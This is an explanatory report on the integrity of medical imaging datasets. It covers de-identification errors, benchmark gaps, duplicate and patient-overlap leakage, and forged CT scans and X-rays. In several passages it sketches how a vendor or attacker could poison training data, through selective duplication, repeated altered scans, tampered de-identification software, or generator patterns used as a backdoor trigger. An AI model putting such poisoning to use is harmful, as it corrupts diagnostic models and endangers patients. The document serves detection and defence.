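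To repair the collection, the team loaded the images into a database and searched for scans with more than one frame of reference. They then gave every slice in each scan the first slice's UID. The search worked because the fault had given slices in the same scan different frames of reference. It would have found nothing if someone had made the same false change to every slice in a scan.

Michie and Doran have seen other faults in data from study sites. Some sites had written "ANON" in the study date field, where other software expects a date, and some had filled fields with more text than DICOM allows. Their repository now usually de-identifies incoming images a second time to correct such problems where it can. This makes the files more usable, but it also means a second program has rewritten them.

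OBIA, the Chinese archive, lets submitters use their own de-identification methods and then checks the result. It sets aside corrupted files, images without a patient ID and images that belong to other patients, and its staff look at every series. Staff are likely to notice a black image or a visible name, but they would probably miss a small, realistic change without the original to compare it with.

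### What the NCI benchmark tests

De-identification is mainly meant to protect privacy, and experts judge it by how well it does so. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (Clunie, Flanders and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal of reducing the risk of re-identification enough to allow unrestricted public sharing. The NCI's benchmark also tests whether software keeps information that researchers need.

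*Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 competition on scans from 322 patients. The scans contained invented identifiers, like those of Billy Rogers, and an answer key listed what software should do with each item. The score was the number of correct actions, with some partial credit, divided by the number of required actions. The ten teams that finished scored between 97.91% and 99.93%.

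Performance differed widely between tasks, which these overall scores don't show. Of the 581,265 required actions, 254,949 were checks that software had kept harmless text, and only 15 concerned identifying text in the pixels. The winning team made errors on 11 of those 15, which barely affected its score. When Pei and colleagues gave each of the ten types of action equal weight, the winner's score fell from 99.93% to 92.39%.

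The lowest score belonged to Michie and Doran, who blame it largely on a technical incompatibility that left them without feedback before the final test. They later raised the score to 99.61% and estimate that only 0.19% of the actions were genuine failures, although they were still discussing parts of the answer key with the organisers.

An earlier NCI project tested a de-identification system built on a Google cloud service. Clunie and colleagues report that the system was more than 98% accurate per action overall, but only 85% accurate at removing identifying text in the harder of two test datasets. It also created some invalid DICOM values, for instance by inserting replacement text that was too long. The project team recommended that a person check all the images.

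The competition also tested for some unintended changes to clinical content, though most discussion of its results concerns identifiers left behind. Software had to leave pixels unchanged unless they contained identifying text. Six of the ten teams failed this test at least once, and the worst result was 864 failures in 29,471 checks, or about 3%. One program covered part of the patient's anatomy. Another removed the words "SEMI-UPRIGHT", which describe the patient's position. In one study description, a program deleted "MASS", the reason for a breast examination, and left the invented ID number that it should have removed.

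The test does not measure how much a change matters. A scan fails if its pixels have changed at all, so a stray white block in the background counts the same as one that hides a tumour. The organisers checked that dates had changed, but not that all of a patient's dates had moved by the same amount. A program could pass while reversing the order of two scans, which could make a shrinking tumour appear to grow. NCI's experiments up to the 2023 workshop also did not cover de-facing.

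The benchmark also does not include an attacker. *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, recommends adding an attempt to re-identify the patients. That would make the benchmark a stricter test of privacy, but would not reveal whether someone had tampered with the software. A good score is evidence against common mistakes, but a program altered to change only certain patients' scans could also score well if no such patients were in the test.

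### Safeguards and their cost to privacy

A hospital can make records easier to trace by computing patient codes with a secret key. An ordinary hash of the patient ID is unsafe, because anyone who knows the method can hash every possible ID and look for a match. Billy Rogers's ID has ten digits, so there are only ten billion possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. DICOM warns against unencrypted hashes for this reason. With a keyed hash, the code is

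code = HMAC(k, ID)

where HMAC is a standard method of combining a key with a hash, and k is a key that only the hospital knows. The same patient gets the same code in every release, which helps a developer to prevent data leakage. If two vendors resell the hospital's data without changing the codes, a buyer can also see that they have sold the same patient.

If a hospital uses the same key to turn patient IDs into codes for every buyer, anyone with two of the datasets can link a patient's records and may learn enough from the combination to recognise the patient. If the key leaks, an attacker can also work out the ID behind a code by trying every possible ID. The hospital can limit the damage by using a different key for each buyer, but then the codes no longer show that two vendors sold the same patient's records. A keyed code also doesn't protect the rest of the record, since someone can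 alter a scan and leave its code intact.

A source can trace a faulty scan only if it can match the scan's code to a patient. Stanford keeps "codebooks" that list each patient's hospital number, research code and date shift, and restricts access to the staff who run the database. A developer who doubts a scan could send its code to such a source, which could check the original and report any difference without revealing the patient's name. The EURAD team can no longer do this because it destroyed its table of codes.

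A codebook is a serious privacy risk, because a thief who obtained it together with the research data could identify the patients. As an alternative, DICOM allows the file itself to carry the original values in encrypted form, readable only with the right key. The source then needs no central codebook, but everyone who receives the file also receives the encrypted identifiers. According to DICOM, an archive may outlast the encryption, so a file that is safe today could reveal the patient's identity decades later.

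Neither a code nor a codebook reveals what the software did to the picture. For that, someone has to compare the pixels before and after. If I is the original image, I′ the de-identified one and M the area that the software was supposed to mask, then

I′(p) = I(p) for every pixel p outside M

A computer can compare every de-identified image with the hospital's original to check that nothing outside the masked areas has changed, and a person can then check that the masked areas cover only text or a face. The comparison has to come before anyone shrinks or compresses the images. It would reveal a mark that the software had added outside the masked areas, but not one that was already in the original.

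The comparison adds little privacy risk if the hospital makes it, because the hospital already has the originals. An outside auditor would need access to identifiable scans. Keeping a log of the changes carries a similar risk, because the log contains the identifiers that the process removed and needs the same protection as the original data. TCIA's logs hold the values of fields before and after each change, and Bennett and colleagues' software also records who made each edit and can reverse it.

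Reliable storage protects against accidental damage after de-identification, but it would also preserve a change made during de-identification. In the slides *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, Clunie calls integrity checks such as hashes and signatures "unusual, unnecessary, expensive" and notes that people usually consider reliable storage and transport sufficient. Clunie edits the DICOM standard, so this is probably a fair description of common practice.

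An auditor could also rerun the same software on the originals and check whether it produces the same files. This requires a record of the exact version and settings. Under DICOM, each file should include a description of the method, but a general description is not enough to repeat the process. Michie and Doran aim to have a test dataset for each of their de-identification profiles and run it whenever they change a script. Results from a cloud service can be harder to reproduce. According to Clunie and colleagues, Google's de-identification service had no fixed versions in the usual sense, and its text recognition kept improving, so the same scan might come out differently a month later.

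To repeat the process exactly, the source would have to keep the original scans and every secret or random value the software used, including the date shifts. Anyone who stole these could undo much of the de-identification. If the source kept using one version of the software, it might also miss names that a newer version would find. A hospital could instead use the newest version for each release and archive that version. The auditor should get a clean copy of the software from its developer, because a copy that someone had tampered with at the hospital would make the same false changes again, and they would appear to be correct.

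## Finding duplicate images and patients

De-identification usually replaces a scan's ID numbers, so a developer who buys from several suppliers has to find repeats by comparing the scans themselves. An exact duplicate has the same pixels as another image, whatever its file name or identifiers. A near-duplicate is a copy that someone has cropped, compressed, brightened or similarly altered. Two scans of one patient taken on different days are not duplicates, but they can distort a test in much the same way.

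### Extra weight in training

A sample that appears several times in the training set adds to the total loss each time. If a dataset has N different samples and sample i appears kᵢ times, the total is

L(θ) = Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ kᵢ × ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

A scan that appears five times in the training set has the weight of five scans. An attacker who could alter only 50 scans might include each one five times to give them the weight of 250. The repeated scans would probably have less effect than 250 different ones, because the model could memorise the 50 scans instead of learning the trigger.

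An attacker could also skew a model by selectively copying genuine scans. For example, if a vendor duplicated only the chest CTs in which a faint shadow had turned out to be harmless, a model trained on the resulting dataset would be more likely to classify such shadows as harmless. A radiologist who reread the copies would not detect the attack, because the scans would be real and correctly labeled.

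In *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025) tested selective copying on artificial data. They generated 100 points in each of two overlapping classes, trained a simple classifier, and then added copies that came mostly from one class. When the copies equalled 40% of the original data, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the more heavily copied class, but fell from 85% to 61% on the other class and from 76% to 72% overall.

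Random copying did less harm. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, test accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.1% when the team added 30% random duplicates, possibly because the model then trained for more steps. The exception was a model trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, whose accuracy fell from 41.2% to 20.9% with 60% duplicates. None of these experiments used medical data.

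### Inflated test scores

Copies can also cause data leakage. If a share q of the test images have copies in the training set, the measured accuracy is

A = q × A_copy + (1 − q) × A_new

where A_copy is the accuracy on the copied images and A_new the accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model is right about 99% of copied images but only 80% of new ones. If 79% of the test images are copies, it will score 95%.

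A vendor that supplied both the training and test scans could use this to hide poor or invented data. Someone who planted a backdoor would need it less, because a backdoor hardly affects ordinary test scores.

The figure of 79% comes from a real dataset, a popular collection of brain MRI images on Kaggle. It merges three older collections and has 7,200 images, 1,600 of them for testing. The curator released a new version in February 2026 and said it had no duplicates and no overlap between the training and test images. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) wanted to use it to compare quantum and conventional models in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, and found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images had a copy in the training set.

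To measure the effect, Duong and colleagues trained the same models on the same images under two sets of rules for separating training and test data. The first rules kept together only the copies that an early, incomplete search had found. The second also kept together the copies found by a better search and all images known to come from the same patient. Accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points lower under the stricter rules. For the fully fine-tuned models, it fell by 3.7 to 4.0 points on test images that had previously had a copy in the training data and by 3.5 to 4.6 points on those that had shared only a patient with it. Accuracy did not clearly fall on images with neither link, which is good evidence that leakage caused the drop. The team withdrew its original estimate that the effect was less than half a point.

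Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, seem at first to contradict this. They examined the same Kaggle collection and found that 460 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical image in the training set. When they removed those images from the test set, the accuracy of nine types of model barely changed, rising by 0.9 points on average. They conclude that a dataset can be badly contaminated without inflating the score.

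The two results are easier to reconcile if the test still contained many copies after the removal. Vangala and colleagues did not search for mirrored or rotated copies, which make up most of the copies Duong's team found. Their training program also mirrored images at random, a common way to add variety, so a mirrored copy would have helped the models almost as much as an exact one. So a developer who removes the obvious duplicates and sees no change in accuracy can't conclude that the test was sound.

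Having the same patients in the training and test sets can raise scores even when no image appears twice. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) used one of the older collections behind the Kaggle dataset. The collection has 3,064 slices from 233 patients and no exact duplicates. They compared a split that kept each patient's slices together with one that assigned slices at random. Four types of model scored 3.2 to 4.6 points higher under the random split. One of them, ResNet50, went from 93.9% to 98.2%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3. A hospital relying on the random split would have overestimated the model's accuracy and how closely its confidence matched that accuracy.

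It is less clear what the models had recognised. Li and Oluwadare ran a further experiment that kept the test images the same and changed only the training images, and just one of its five planned statistical tests gave a clear result. They could not tell whether the models had recognised the patient's anatomy or scanner settings shared by that patient's slices.

Pathology datasets have similar problems. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the training and test sets of one benchmark, WSI-Bench, share 83.1% of their cases. Another benchmark, WSI-VQA, correctly separates its training and test patients, but every case in its test set also appears in WSI-Bench's training set. A developer who trained a model on WSI-Bench and tested it on WSI-VQA would be testing only on patients from the training data, even though different teams made the two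 datasets.

### Copies with identical pixels

The simplest way to find copies is to compute a cryptographic hash of each file and look for repeated hashes. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a check of this kind that found 12 duplicates among 2,000 JPEG images of rare neurological diseases. The researchers note that it could not have found recompressed copies, neighbouring slices or other images of the same patient.

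A file hash is of little use for finding duplicate DICOM images that two vendors have de-identified separately, because the descriptive fields will differ. TCIA, the public cancer imaging archive, therefore hashes only the pixels, as Bennett and colleagues describe. Two copies then match even if every UID and patient code is different.

One shared hash is weak evidence of a duplicate, since blank slices and scanner test patterns recur throughout a large archive, so TCIA's staff look for many slices that repeat the same number of times. In one search they found three series with 186 slices in common. All three came from a single scan of 206 slices. Each was missing different slices at the ends, and the slice positions had new numbers, so a hash of the whole scan would have missed the match.

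The team also looked into 1,948 hashes that occurred exactly twice and traced them to four cases of duplicated patient data. One patient had taken part in two studies, so both copies belonged in the archive. The other three were mistakes. In two cases, identical data was in both the training and the test set, which Bennett and colleagues say would have compromised any research that relied on the split.

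They also list detecting fraudulent submissions as a use. A study site that invented a second patient by copying the first one's scans would be easy to catch this way, but only if it left the pixels unchanged. Changing one pixel by one shade of grey is enough to prevent a match, and a short program could do that to every slice. Routine conversion from DICOM to shrunken PNG images would also prevent a match.

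### Resized, mirrored and rotated copies

To compute a perceptual hash, software shrinks an image and records its coarse pattern of light and dark, often in 64 bits. Similar images produce hashes that differ in only a few bits, so the developer chooses how many bits can differ for two images to count as possible duplicates.

Perceptual hashing works poorly on its own for medical images, because all chest X-rays have much the same coarse pattern. Vangala and colleagues tested one common type of perceptual hash on a set of children's chest X-rays in which stricter comparisons had found no duplicates. When they counted images as duplicates if their hashes differed by up to five bits, the method wrongly flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates.

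They had more success with correlation, which compares two shrunken images pixel by pixel:

ρ(x, x′) = Σₚ (xₚ − x̄)(x′ₚ − x̄′) / √[Σₚ (xₚ − x̄)² × Σₚ (x′ₚ − x̄′)²]

Here xₚ is the brightness of pixel p in the first image and x̄ is that image's average brightness. The result is 1 if the patterns are identical, and brightening the whole image or raising its contrast doesn't change it. The threshold has to be high because even unrelated scans of the same body part look alike. For a typical chest X-ray in the clean set, the best match had a correlation of 0.90. With a threshold of 0.98, Vangala and colleagues flagged none of those X-rays but found the 460 copied brain images.

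Comparing every pair of images takes a lot of computation in a large dataset, because n images form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 26 million for the 7,200 Kaggle images and about 500 billion for a million images. Duong and colleagues therefore used a perceptual hash to pick out likely pairs and correlation to confirm them. They accepted a pair if the hashes differed in at most 8 of 64 bits and the correlation between 64-by-64-pixel versions of the images was at least 0.95.

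Their early search found 6,547 pairs, 385 of them exact, and linked 757 test images to the training set. Repeating the comparison for all eight combinations of mirroring and 90-degree rotation added 18,076 pairs and raised the number of linked test images to 1,269. Many slices appeared in the collection two to five times, typically once mirrored in greyscale and once unmirrored in colour. One group consisted of 83 processed copies of a single slice.

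The team checked a sample of pairs by eye. All 130 accepted pairs showed either the same image or two slices from the same examination. Most of the 40 rejected pairs did too, which means the search missed some matches but produced few, if any, false ones.

Matching images to their originals can also expose changed labels. Duong and colleagues traced 4,846 of the Kaggle images to their originals in an older collection. Thirteen were labelled "pituitary tumour" on Kaggle but "meningioma" in the original. Another 76 test images came from a set that the curator said had been replaced because of labelling problems. None of this suggests an attack, but the same comparison would reveal a poisoned copy of a public dataset if the attacker had changed the labels and the developer could get the original.

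Searching for duplicates can also reveal that two datasets are not independent. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of SARTAJ, another brain MRI collection, was also in the Kaggle collection. A researcher who trained a model on the Kaggle images and used SARTAJ as an external test set would mostly be testing the model on its training images.

### Scans that a vendor sells twice

Cropping or slightly rotating an image shifts its pixels out of alignment with the original, which makes both perceptual hashes and correlation less reliable. Embeddings are less affected by such changes. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an image, and similar images have similar lists. Truong and colleagues at Bayer use embeddings to find copies of whole CT and MRI scans.

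One of their reasons is that different brokers resell the same images. They add that a single vendor may sell images again for another task, sometimes after slight processing. They cite no cases or figures, so it is unclear how common this is. A developer who unknowingly bought a scan twice would give it double weight in training. If the developer had bought the second dataset as an independent test, the overlap would inflate the results.

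The method compares scans slice by slice. A network trained on ordinary photographs turns every slice of every stored scan into an embedding. For a new scan with n slices, the software finds the stored slice closest to each one and notes which scan it belongs to. It then adds up the matches for the three stored scans that received the most, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and divides by the number of slices:

c = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / n

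The software flags the new scan as a possible duplicate if c is above 0.7711. If 70 of its 100 slices matched scan A, six matched scan B and four matched scan C, c would be 0.80 and the scan would be flagged. Counting matches across the whole scan limits the influence of slices at the edges, which are mostly background and can match almost anything.

Truong and colleagues chose the threshold using unaltered copies and six kinds of slightly altered copies. They found the threshold that best separated each kind from other scans, then kept the one that worked best across all seven kinds. They tested it on 443 stored scans, copies of those scans, and 444 scans that were not in the database. The software flagged 99.8% of the unaltered copies, 98.7% of those cropped by 5%, 97.3% of those with light noise, and 96.4% of those with light blur. Its worst result was 88.5%, for copies rotated by five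 degrees.

The software failed more often on copies with stronger changes. The next table shows the share of altered copies it matched to the right original. These results come from the scans the team used to develop the method, with a separate threshold for each test, so they probably overstate the software's accuracy somewhat.

| Change to the copy | Mildest | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
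| Cropping by 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% | 99.4% | 96.0% | 81.6% | 62.9% |
| Rotation by 5°, 10°, 15° or 20° | 87.8% | 85.2% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| Blur with a width of 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 82.0% | 52.4% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 | 97.8% | 85.7% | 30.5% | 6.6% |

Heavy blur or noise would ruin a scan for training, so an attacker hiding copies would have little use for either. Rotation is a more realistic problem, because slightly rotated scans are still usable and the software missed between one in eight and one in five of them. Truong and colleagues did not test mirrored copies, which were very common in the Kaggle collection, or copies with several mild changes at once.

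False alarms are a bigger obstacle in practice. Averaged over the seven kinds of copy, the method had a sensitivity of 0.9645, the share of copies it flagged. Its specificity, the share of other scans that it correctly left alone, was 0.8559. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 scans, of which 100 duplicate scans it already has. The expected results are

- duplicates found: 100 × 0.9645 ≈ 96
- false alarms: 9,900 × (1 − 0.8559) ≈ 1,427

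Only about one flagged scan in 16 would be a real duplicate. Reviewing all 1,523 flagged scans at one minute each would take a person about 25 hours. The specificity would have to exceed 99% for real duplicates to outnumber false alarms.

The example assumes that the error rates would be the same with a much larger database, which nobody has tested. The true specificity may also be slightly higher than measured, because some of the "false" alarms turned out to be real. Truong and colleagues found 28 pairs of possible duplicates, mostly brain MRIs, in the public ten-task collection that supplied the test scans. One pair differed only in brightness.

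A developer can reduce the work by adding a second automatic check, as Duong's team did, or by searching only where a duplicate would do the most harm. Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues took the second approach in *The SLICE-3D dataset* (2024), with more than 400,000 photographs of skin lesions from seven centres. They first compared all pairs of images and found no exact duplicates. For each lesion with a biopsy result, they then used embeddings to find the most similar lesion without one and had people compare the two. Fewer than 5% of these pairs showed the same lesion, and the team removed the photograph without a biopsy result from each of those. They did not search for near-duplicates among the lesions without biopsies, which made up most of the collection.

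### Different scans of the same patient

None of these methods is meant to recognise a patient who returns a year later for another scan. Where patient codes are missing or unreliable, the alternative is to compare body features that change little over time.

*Fingerprint method applied to data from a phase III clinical trial* (Edenbrandt, 2024) uses scans from a lymphoma trial to test software that checks whether two CT scans show the same person. The software outlines the left and right hip bones on both scans, lines them up and measures how well they match. If the match is below 80% on both sides, the software classifies the scans as showing different people.

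Edenbrandt downloaded scans of 130 patients from TCIA and compared 286 pairs of scans, each supposedly of the same person. One patient had three scans. Two matched each other at 97%, but the third matched them at only about 30%, which is typical of two different people. Edenbrandt then compared the third scan with one scan from each of the other 129 patients and found a single match, again at 97%, because someone had filed a woman's scan under a man's trial number.

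Hashing the pixels would not have exposed this mistake, because the scan was not a copy of another scan. The mismatch in sex was also hard to notice, since de-identification can remove the patient's sex and age from the file and the doctors who read the scans were looking for tumours. The test was small, and because the data contained only one known error, it can't show how often the method misses errors. The method also needs scans that include the hips.

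Other researchers train a neural network to recognise patients without telling it which body part to use. Gaspar Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Fingerprinting*, developed theirs specifically to find people who appear in more than one dataset. During training, the network receives an image a, another image p of the same patient, and an image n of someone else. It learns to reduce the loss

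ℓ(a, p, n) = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the stranger's image is further away than the patient's own by at least a margin α. After training, images of one patient should lie close together, even if the network has never seen that patient before.

The team tested the network on chest X-rays of patients who were not in the training data. Given one X-ray, it had to pick out another of the same patient from a group. It was right 99.1% of the time in a group of 20 people and 92.3% in a group of 1,000. An older network that used sharper images was right 98.5% of the time with 1,000 people. A standard measure of visual similarity was right 9.6% of the time, so recognising a patient is much harder than recognising a copied image. On brain MRI, the new network was right 98.9% of the time among 100 people, but that test compared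 different types of MRI image of the same patient, which may well have come from one session.

These tests are easier than the real task because the right patient was always in the group. When a developer merges two datasets, most patients in one will not be in the other, and the software has to recognise that there is no match. Checking every patient in one dataset of 10,000 against every patient in another takes 100 million comparisons. If the software mistook two different patients for the same person just once in 100,000 comparisons, it would produce about 1,000 false matches. Gaspar Alves and colleagues do not report a false-match rate.

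### One person under two trial numbers

Study sites can also create duplicate participants. A site might enrol one person twice, or record one person's heartbeat several times and file the results under different names. The same person could then end up in both the training and test sets, even if the developer splits the trial's data by participant number.

Clario, a company that handles heart recordings and medical images for drug trials, sells a service that looks for duplicate electrocardiograms (ECGs). A white paper by Gay, Couderc and colleagues (2026), *An AI-based framework to identify duplicate ECGs in clinical trials*, explains that a neural network compares every pair of ECGs in a study and gives each pair a dissimilarity score. The software labels a pair from two different participants "anomalous" if it scores below 0.1, "suspect" from 0.1 to 0.5, and "normal" above 0.5. A cardiologist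 then reviews the suspicious recordings.

The white paper demonstrates the method on 1,290 ECGs from 43 participants, after Clario deliberately swapped the labels of three recordings between two people. The software flagged three ECGs as anomalous and correctly identified the two participants. It also flagged four others as suspect, but nobody had tampered with those, so they may have been false alarms.

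Clario then applied the software to two sites in a real phase III trial. One site had no suspicious results. The other had eight scores below 0.1 in the grid comparing its participants, though each pair may appear twice in that grid. Gay and colleagues do not say whether a cardiologist or the trial's sponsor confirmed that any participants were duplicates. They also give no error rates, although they had validation recordings from 120 people. They acknowledge that the thresholds may need to change in long studies because a person's ECG can change over time. Clario sells the software, and its account shows that the idea is plausible but not how well it works.

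### The threat to privacy

Software that finds the same patient in two research datasets can also link a de-identified scan to a named one. Someone with access to a hospital's archive could match a patient's scan to one in a public dataset and learn any information the dataset contains about that patient.

Matching scans from the same patient doesn't require advanced technology. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) used MRI scans from which software had removed everything except the brain, so there was no face to recognise. They aligned the scans with standard free tools, evened out the brightness and compared them using simple similarity measures, without training a network. The matches were almost perfect, even between different scanners and in people whose memory or thinking had declined. Sharma and colleagues used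 only scans whose links they already knew and did not try to identify anyone.

If a vendor shares embeddings instead of images so that a buyer can check for overlap before paying, patients could still be re-identified. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that embeddings from all the pretrained models it tested allowed a high rate of re-identification, and concludes that they are not safe for privacy.

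Pixel hashes reveal much less, because a person needs the exact image to recognise its hash. Two vendors could compare lists of hashes to find the identical scans they both sell, without showing each other any others. They would miss altered copies and repeat patients. To find those, someone has to hold both sets of scans or embeddings. A hospital that supplied both vendors could make the comparison with the least added risk, since it already knows who the patients are. A buyer may need the suppliers' permission, particularly if its contract forbids making patients identifiable, as Annalise.ai's did.

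## Recognising altered and synthetic medical images

A search for duplicates helps only if the developer has two versions of an image to compare. If a vendor supplies a CT scan with a digitally added tumour, or an entirely synthetic X-ray, the developer may have no original and must judge the image alone. Radiologists are unreliable at spotting such images. Software can do better, but its accuracy depends heavily on which generator made the image and which hospital the real images came from.

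### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered chest CTs from the public LIDC-IDRI collection using a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that improve by competing, one producing images and the other learning to tell them from real ones. The software replaced only a small block of lung with new tissue that fitted the surroundings, either adding large nodules that looked like cancer or removing existing ones.

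Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had altered any of them. The team had added tumours to 30, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unchanged. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours. They missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of the scans with tumours removed, although the paper's summary gives 94%. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the unchanged scans, so the errors on the altered scans came from the alterations rather than from poor reading.

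The team also tested a lung cancer screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. The paper's text says the model was wrong every time, but its detailed results do not support that.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed, though each figure is based on only 15 readings. The warning also led to many false alarms, and the radiologists had little confidence in their answers.

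Cruder forgeries were easy to spot. When the team pasted real tumours into healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also judged three of ten genuine scans to be fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had a different grain from the tissue around them.

### From a wrong diagnosis to a wrong label

Radiologists' readings often become training labels. Radiologists marked the nodule positions in LIDC-IDRI, and the reports in the MIMIC-CXR chest X-ray collection come from routine clinical care, as Maertens, Brykman and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating the unseen peril*. If someone alters a scan before a radiologist reads it, the radiologist may unknowingly write a false report, and the scan and report can enter a training set together.

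Having several experts label each scan would not reliably prevent altered scans from being mislabelled. The three radiologists and the screening model in Mirsky's study agreed closely with one another, but they mostly gave the same wrong answer on the altered scans.

Comparing the developer's copy of a scan with the hospital's original might not reveal tampering. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on its way from the scanner to the archive. An attacker who altered a scan at that point would leave the archive with only the false version. A digital signature made at the scanner would reveal the change, but the team had never seen a hospital use one.

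How much an altered scan harms a model depends on where the scan's label comes from. If someone edits a tumour out of a scan before a radiologist labels it, the radiologist will probably label the lung clear. The model loses an example of cancer but learns little that is false about how cancer looks. If the label comes from a biopsy that found cancer, the model learns to associate a clear lung with cancer, and enough such scans could make it less accurate.

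The model might also learn to recognise traces of the alteration itself. *Overview of ImageCLEFMedical 2025 GANs Task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier round of a research competition confirmed that generators leave distinctive patterns in synthetic medical images, which let participants trace an image to the model that made it. In principle, such a pattern could act as a backdoor trigger that no radiologist would see. Mirsky and colleagues did not test this, because they altered scans used for diagnosis, not training.

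### Reader studies from 2026

Image generators have since become much easier to use. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (RSNA, 2026) describes a study of X-rays made with ChatGPT, which RSNA published in its journal *Radiology* in March 2026. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 154 X-rays of various body parts, half of them real and half made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. At first they were asked only to rate the images and give diagnoses. Seven (41%) noticed without being told that some of the X-rays were artificial.

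Once the radiologists knew that some of the images were AI-generated, they classified 75% correctly on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. The radiologists then reviewed 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator built by Stanford researchers. They classified 70% of these correctly on average, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

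*Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports the accuracy of four general-purpose AI models on the same test. On the ChatGPT images, GPT-4o was right 85.1% of the time, GPT-5 82.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 59.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen set, so it may have been better at recognising images it had generated than synthetic X-rays in general. The study ran from April to August 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

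The most common giveaway was overly smooth bone of even thickness, which readers noted in 47% of cases, followed by uniform grain in 35%. Training radiologists to look for these signs could help for a while, but the researchers acknowledge that newer generators may not produce them.

A second study, by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh, published in *Clinical Radiology* in July, had many more readers but few images. In an online survey, 182 radiologists judged 20 synthetic and 10 real images, and recognised 75.0% of the synthetic ones and 83.4% of the real ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. They correctly classified 91% of X-rays, 88% of ultrasound images, 77% of MRI scans and 70% of CT scans.

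With only 30 images, one convincing forgery can greatly change the figure for a type of scan. The three hardest to recognise were all head CTs, and only 24% of readers recognised the most convincing one. AuntMinnie says the differences between scan types were not statistically significant, though the p-value it prints, 0.015, would usually count as significant. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* reports that the forgeries also came from an old generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which the researchers had adapted with 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan.

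Images from newer generators are harder to recognise as synthetic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used image models from OpenAI and Google to make 1,280 chest X-rays, each showing one of four conditions, such as pneumonia. Four radiologists judged these and 320 real X-rays one at a time. They knew they were looking for synthetic images but recognised only 45.0% of them, and they mistook 7.6% of the real X-rays for synthetic ones.

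The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the X-rays that the models had made from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray, because much of the anatomy and texture still resembled a real patient's. Wang and colleagues also showed the readers some of the forgeries they had missed, each next to a real X-ray of the same condition, and the readers picked out the forgery about 80% of the time. A developer checking a purchased dataset would rarely have such a pair.

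If these rates held for a purchased dataset of 10,000 chest X-rays, 250 of them made from real X-rays in this way, a radiologist who looked at every image would find

- synthetic images: 250 × 0.34 = 85
- false alarms: 9,750 × 0.076 ≈ 741

About one flagged image in ten would be synthetic, and 165 synthetic images would remain. Readers could do worse in practice, because 80% of the images in the experiment were synthetic and the readers may have been unusually suspicious. They also disagreed a lot about which images were fake, so a second reader would flag many images that the first did not.

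### How forensic detectors work

Software can measure details that people don't notice. One approach examines the noise in an image. If D(x) is a smoothed version of the image x, the software computes the residual

r = x − D(x)

which contains fine grain and little anatomy. In a photograph, the camera's sensor leaves a characteristic pattern in the residual. A patch with a different pattern may come from somewhere else, and an image without a normal pattern may never have come from a camera.

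Detection methods designed for camera images do not suit CT scans, because a computer reconstructs each slice from many X-ray measurements, which changes the noise. Mirsky and colleagues found that one such method did not work on their altered scans without adaptation. Heavy JPEG compression also reduces accuracy, and *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) reports a larger loss for images from Midjourney than for those from an older type of generator, probably because JPEG discards the fine detail that contains most of the evidence.

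Another approach uses reconstruction error. The software passes an image through a network that compresses it and rebuilds it, written R, and measures the average squared difference between the pixels:

e(x) = (1/P) × Σₚ (xₚ − R(x)ₚ)²

Here P is the number of pixels. If R resembles the generator that made the image, the error tends to be small, because the image already has the structure that such a network produces. Real images usually lose more detail when reconstructed. *RED* (2026) describes a refined version that follows the reconstruction from coarse shapes to fine detail, and reports that it had the highest average accuracy of the detectors compared on six collections of ordinary images.

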